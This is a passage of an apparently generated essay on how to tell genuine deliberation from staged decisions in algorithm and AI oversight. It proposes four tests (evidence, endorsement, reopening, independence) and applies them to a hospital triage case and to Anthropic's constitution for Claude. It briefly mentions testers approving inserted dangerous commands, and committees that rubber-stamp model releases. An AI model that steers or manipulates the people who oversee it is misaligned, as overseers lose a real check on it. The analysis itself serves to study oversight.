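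This answers Green's objection if organizations measure the results before they rely on the oversight. For instance, an employment service could give advisers past cases that the algorithm is known to have gotten wrong and count how many they correct. But Gaube and colleagues propose a framework and don't test whether organizations would adopt it. An employer that bought a system to save time has a reason not to run such a test, because it might show that staff need ten minutes per case.

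Overseers also need a way to challenge the system itself. If Austrian advisers kept moving the same kind of job seeker out of the low group, that would be evidence of a fault in the algorithm. Someone with the authority to change or withdraw the algorithm would have to collect those corrections. Otherwise the advisers would only be correcting individual mistakes, which would make it easier for the service to keep using the algorithm.

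## How to tell deliberation from a staged choice

An employment service can truthfully tell a job seeker that her adviser had full authority to overrule the algorithm, and she may still ask why she should accept the result. Philosophers answer this kind of question in several ways, and they disagree about what is wrong with an engineered decision.

### What could make a decision legitimate

On the simplest account, a decision is legitimate if it results from a fair procedure, but it is hard to know where the procedure starts. The flying club counted everyone's vote equally, so its decision looks fair if the procedure began with the vote, but much less fair if it began when Levine and Plott wrote the agenda.

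Fairness may not be enough either. David Estlund points out in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that tossing a coin treats everybody equally, yet few people would want to make laws that way, because a coin toss doesn't respond to reasons.

Joshua Cohen argues in *Deliberation and Democratic Legitimacy* (1989) that outcomes are legitimate if and only if they could be the object of a free and reasoned agreement among equals. Being equals means, among other things, that each person can put issues on the agenda, propose solutions and criticize other people's. A form with two boxes violates this condition even if everyone who signs it is happy. Its preparer can't justify it by saying that free discussion could have led to the same result, because Cohen wants real institutions to mirror the ideal procedure, which means the discussion has to take place.

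Jürgen Habermas similarly argues in *Between Facts and Norms* (1992) that a norm is valid only if everyone it might affect could agree to it in rational discussion. In earlier work, he distinguishes people who are trying to reach an understanding from people who are trying to get a result. Manipulation happens when one side secretly pursues a result while letting the others believe that everyone is trying to reach an understanding. If Berman is right about July 1965, that describes Johnson's debate. This distinction also explains why an open sales pitch is less troubling than a sham consultation.

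In *Republicanism* (1997), Philip Pettit argues that people are unfree if somebody can interfere with them at will, even if that person is kind and never does so. Public decisions therefore need to be open to effective challenge. He added a test in *On the People's Terms* (2012): someone who loses should be able to blame tough luck rather than a hostile will. Members who lost the vote on the club's planes couldn't honestly do that once they knew who had written the agenda. But a right to challenge may achieve little if the challenge comes late, as Haringey's claimants found when they won in court and got no money back.

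Richard Arneson, by contrast, argues in *Defending the Purely Instrumental Account of Democratic Legitimacy* (2003) that only results matter, so democratic government is legitimate only if it produces better results than the alternatives. On this view, an engineered choice is not necessarily wrong if the preparer is wise and the committee is foolish.

Stone and Mittelstadt use the philosopher Seth Lazar's distinction between whether the right person exercises power, whether that person does so in the right way, and whether it serves the right ends. A clerk who tricks a committee into approving a safe model meets only the last condition.

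Stone and Mittelstadt doubt that one theory fits every automated decision. Consent often fails because people can't see how a system works or avoid using it. Appeals to reasons that all citizens could accept leave many practical questions unanswered. Stone and Mittelstadt are cautiously optimistic about democratic authorization, but think the right method depends on the kind of power and the burdens the method would impose. The right safeguards against engineered choices seem to depend on the same things. A club buying planes can reasonably use fewer safeguards than a company releasing an AI model, because most of the people the model puts at risk take no part in the decision.

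### A say that comes too late

People often judge a procedure by whether they had a say. Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990), in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice*, tested whether this holds even when the decision has already been made. They gave 179 students a task and a goal for it. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter set the goal, some only afterwards, and the rest not at all.

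People who spoke beforehand rated the procedure fairest, but those who spoke only afterwards still rated it fairer than those who had no chance to speak. A greater sense of control explained part of the benefit of speaking, but not all of it.

One explanation is that people value being asked as a sign of respect, which matters to them for its own sake. But *Revisiting the Instrumentality of Voice* (Hildreth, Moore and Blader, 2014) notes that people who speak after a decision often believe their words might still affect what they get. The 1990 result therefore doesn't prove that people were content merely to be heard.

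Their own experiment shows that having a say can easily raise people's hopes. They asked 129 students to list uses for a cardboard box and told them that the more creative half would win $5. Some students then had four minutes to explain why their ideas were more creative than other people's, while the others wrote about their home towns. Before hearing the results, those who had made their case were about 0.6 standard deviations more confident of winning. Nobody had graded the lists. The experimenters announced winners at random, and everyone got the $5 in the end. Over two studies, these hopes explained only part of why people who had a say thought the procedure was fairer.

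Either explanation suits someone staging a consultation. A sham hearing gives people the appearance of respect if respect is what they value, and leads them to overestimate their influence if they value that instead.

A sham can also backfire. In 1979, Robert Folger and colleagues found that people who had been given a say and then got a poor result could be *less* satisfied than people who had never been asked, if they learned that a peer also thought the result was unfair. Folger called this the frustration effect. Lind and Tyler, reviewing the research in 1988, thought such effects were rare. That isn't very reassuring, because people don't recognize a good sham, so it would look like a success in satisfaction surveys.

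### Four tests

Since the feeling of fairness is such a poor guide, an outsider needs other ways to tell whether a decision was open. I suggest four:

1. **Evidence:** Could different evidence have changed the result?
2. **Endorsement:** Would the chooser still endorse the decision after learning how somebody had prepared it?
3. **Reopening:** Could the chooser have added options, or can the chooser still reopen the question?
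4. **Independence:** Did someone without a stake in the result prepare the material, or at least check it?

The evidence test is the most direct way to detect a predetermined decision. It can expose a company that would ship its model even after a refusal, or a reviewer who approves everything. An organization can sometimes run the test as an experiment, as Anthropic did when it inserted dangerous commands into a coding session.

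A decision can pass this test and still be engineered. The judge in the courtroom model would have acquitted anyone who tested "innocent", so evidence did change her verdicts, but the prosecutor steered her by choosing which test to run. "Different evidence" therefore has to include evidence that somebody could realistically have gathered but didn't.

The test can also be too strict. A hospital board might refuse to rank patients by race no matter how much money it would save, and nobody would call that refusal staged. People can hold fixed principles without staging a choice, provided they don't invite evidence on a question those principles have already settled.

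Theories of autonomy support the endorsement test. John Christman argued in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) that a desire is a person's own only if she didn't resist the way it developed, or wouldn't have resisted if she had paid attention to it. The test also catches manipulation that uses only true statements. If someone learns that a colleague reworded a question until she gave the answer the colleague wanted, she may well withdraw it.

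But the preparation can also influence the endorsement. Buijsman and colleagues divide autonomy into competence, which includes monitoring one's own thinking, and authenticity, which means acting on values that are one's own. They worry that AI advice can damage authenticity as well as competence, because long use of a system may shift people's values without their noticing. A manager who has spent years with a program that rewards speed may come to care more about speed, and then sincerely endorse whatever the program recommends.

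People also tend to forgive a process that gave them what they wanted. They can correct for this by asking whether they would accept the same preparation if it had favoured the other side. Haringey's officials, for example, could have asked whether a booklet that mentioned only a tax rise, and left out cuts to support, would have been fair.

Even a sincere endorsement covers only the chooser, and not third parties such as the innocent people the judge convicts.

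The reopening test comes closest to what Cohen and Pettit ask for. It is often easy to check because the power to add an option is usually written in the rules. Its weakness is that people may not use that power. Johnson could have asked for the missing case for withdrawal, and Anthropic's testers could have refused the commands they approved. A chooser also needs some idea of what is missing before she can ask for it.

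If members could reopen a decision without limit, opponents could wear everybody else down by repeatedly asking for another vote, and patients or customers wouldn't know which decisions they could rely on. A sensible rule would let members add options before the vote and reopen the question afterwards if they had new evidence. Reopening works only while the decision is reversible, so it can't undo the publication of a model's weights.

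The independence test has the best experimental support, from the audit reform in Gujarat, although that reform included other changes too. Outsiders may also know too little to notice a flaw that a committee's own engineers might catch, and those with no stake in the decision may not care enough to look for it.

Somebody also has to choose the independent person. If nobody suitable is neutral, two preparers with opposed interests, like a prosecutor and a defence lawyer, may work better.

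I would give the evidence test the most weight for AI oversight decisions, because oversight is meant to stop something if it turns out to be dangerous. The other tests help show whether the chooser was likely to see the evidence that mattered. A decision doesn't need a perfect score on any of them, and one that does badly on one test may do well enough on the others.

### When a backup has fixed the outcome

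Harry Frankfurt's *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969) contains a difficult case for the evidence test. A man called Black wants Jones to do something. Black can make Jones do it but prefers not to reveal himself unnecessarily, so he waits and will intervene only if Jones is about to decide otherwise. Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, and Black never intervenes.

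Jones couldn't have avoided doing it, yet the choice seems to be his own. Frankfurt concludes that people can be morally responsible for what they did even if they couldn't have done otherwise.

Critics such as David Widerker ask how Black knows what Jones is about to decide. If some earlier sign guarantees the decision, the example assumes that Jones's choices are already determined, which is part of the dispute. If the sign doesn't guarantee it, Jones could still have decided differently.

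A company doesn't have this problem, because it can wait for the vote and then ignore it. Suppose the safety committee studies the evidence well and approves a model that the company would have shipped anyway. The members could have voted no, and they are responsible for voting yes. If they had approved it carelessly, they couldn't excuse that by pointing out that their vote made no difference.

But customers want the committee to be a safeguard as well as to have responsible members. A disconnected smoke alarm is silent in a house that isn't on fire, just like a working one, so its silence shouldn't reassure anyone. Frankfurt's case therefore shows that a choice can belong to the chooser, but not that it worked as a safeguard.

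The evidence test covers both whether different evidence could have changed the vote and whether a different vote could have changed the result. A committee can do well on the first question and still fail the second.

Failing the second test isn't always a fault. Suppose the committee refuses to release a model that a regulator would have blocked anyway. The outcome was fixed, as in Frankfurt's example, but the refusal seems legitimate because the regulator has its own authority to say no and everyone knows about it. The company that ignores its committee, however, is using a power that its own rules gave to the committee, and hiding that it does so.

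### Nudges and right answers

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularized the word "nudge" in their 2008 book *Nudge*, would object that these tests are too strict. They might say that if no wording or agenda is neutral, the preparer may as well arrange things so that people choose well.

The four tests check whether the chooser could find out about a slant and correct for it, so they don't require a neutral presentation. A nudge in Thaler and Sunstein's sense can do well on them because it must be easy to avoid. The two-box form isn't such a nudge, since it has no box for refusing.

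Thaler and Sunstein also borrow a publicity principle from John Rawls, under which a government shouldn't use a nudge it would be unable or unwilling to defend in public. This resembles the endorsement test, except that the person who prepares the choice answers it instead of the chooser.

Some evidence suggests that nudges can work even when they are disclosed. In *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged* (2015), the economist George Loewenstein and colleagues gave people forms about end-of-life care with one option already selected. The preselected option still influenced people who had been told about it. Perhaps they didn't mind the nudge, or perhaps knowing about it wasn't enough to escape it. Disclosure is worth having in either case, but people who keep the default after a warning haven't necessarily endorsed it.

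A further objection is that the engineered result may be the right one. If 90 out of 100 models are safe, a committee that approves everything is right 90 times. A more careful committee that catches eight of the ten unsafe models but wrongly refuses nine safe ones is right only 89 times (81 + 8).

By this count the rubber stamp does better, but it releases ten unsafe models, compared with the careful committee's two. If one unsafe release does far more damage than one mistaken refusal, the careful committee is better even on Arneson's view. A good result is also a weak defence in any single case, because a committee that never looks at the evidence can truthfully say nine times out of ten that the model it approved was safe.

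The objection is harder to answer if the preparer is the better judge. Perhaps the engineers are nearly always right and the committee is easily frightened. The company could then change its rules and let the engineers decide. It would lose the reassurance of a separate committee, but outsiders would know whose judgement they were relying on. If the engineers steer the committee instead, outsiders are still reassured by it even though it no longer provides an independent check.

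### One decision, open and staged

In a hypothetical case, a hospital uses a program to rank patients by how soon a specialist should see them, based on their chest scans. A nurse reports that the program put a patient with lung cancer at the back of the queue. The hospital's nine-member board must decide whether to keep or withdraw the program.

In both versions of the story, an audit of 1,000 past cancer cases finds that the program delayed 12 of them, and the board votes 7 to 2 to keep it.

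| Test | Open version | Staged version |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Before the audit, the board agrees to withdraw the program if it delayed more than 15 patients, and leaves itself free to withdraw it for other reasons | The chief executive has already signed a three-year contract with no way out and dismissed the staff who used to sort the scans |
| Endorsement | Members know who prepared the papers and how | Members don't know about the contract |
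| Reopening | A member asks for figures on patients over 80, and the board waits a week for them | The paper offers "keep" and "keep with extra training" |
| Independence | A patients' group picks a radiologist from another hospital, who draws the cases at random | The company that sells the program picks the cases |

The audit figure, the vote and the decision are all the same. The minutes could look similar too, especially if the members of the staged board ask good questions.

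Suppose the open board hears patients for 20 minutes before it votes, while the staged board hears them for two hours. The experiments on voice suggest that patients who don't know about the contract could easily rate the staged hearing as fairer.

In the open version, the count of 12 delayed patients is a fair estimate of how often the program fails. The true number could be far higher in the staged version, because the seller may have left out the difficult scans.

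Both versions are imperfect examples. Someone on the open board could have guessed the audit's result and proposed a limit of 15 because the program would stay under it. The staged board could still demand to see the contract, find out what it would cost to break, and hire new staff, which would make the decision more open than the chief executive had intended. The tests therefore describe a decision at a particular time, and a determined decision-maker can sometimes change the result.

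### Anthropic's standard for its own model

AI systems may increasingly prepare decisions like this one, so their developers also need a view about legitimacy. Anthropic published a constitution for its model Claude in January 2026, which describes the character and behaviour the company wants the model to have. Part of it concerns refusing to help people seize or keep power illegitimately. Claude is supposed to consider three things:

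- whether people gain or use the power through a process widely recognized as fair, or through fraud, coercion, deception or getting round the law
- whether the power remains subject to meaningful checks, such as courts, elections and a free press
- whether they act openly or rely on concealment

The staged hospital decision does badly on concealment, and the board is only a weak check on it. But Anthropic wrote this standard with much larger abuses of power in mind, and it has no separate test for who chose the evidence. The prosecutor in the courtroom model acts lawfully and openly before a judge who can acquit, so he could meet all three conditions and still get 30 innocent people convicted.

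The constitution's rules on manipulation are more useful for a model that writes briefings. Claude shouldn't influence people in ways that bypass their reason, and it should treat it as a warning sign if it would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone. This disclosure test is close to the publicity principle, but it applies to whoever prepares the briefing, before the decision, instead of to the chooser afterwards.

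On safety questions, the constitution gives Anthropic's official decision-making processes the final say over Claude. Its stated reason is that current laws and norms make the company responsible for training and overseeing its model, not that Anthropic is especially wise. This is an appeal to authorization rather than to good results. Stone and Mittelstadt would accept part of it, since they don't ask for a new justification of power that has already been made legitimate. But they do ask for one when technology creates a new kind of power. A law that lets a company develop a product doesn't obviously settle who should shape the advice an AI system gives to millions of people.

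Anthropic also wrote the standard Claude would use to judge Anthropic's conduct. If an employee asked Claude to draft the safety committee's two-box form, the constitution would give Claude grounds to suggest a third box, but only if Claude knew that the company's rules allowed the committee to refuse.
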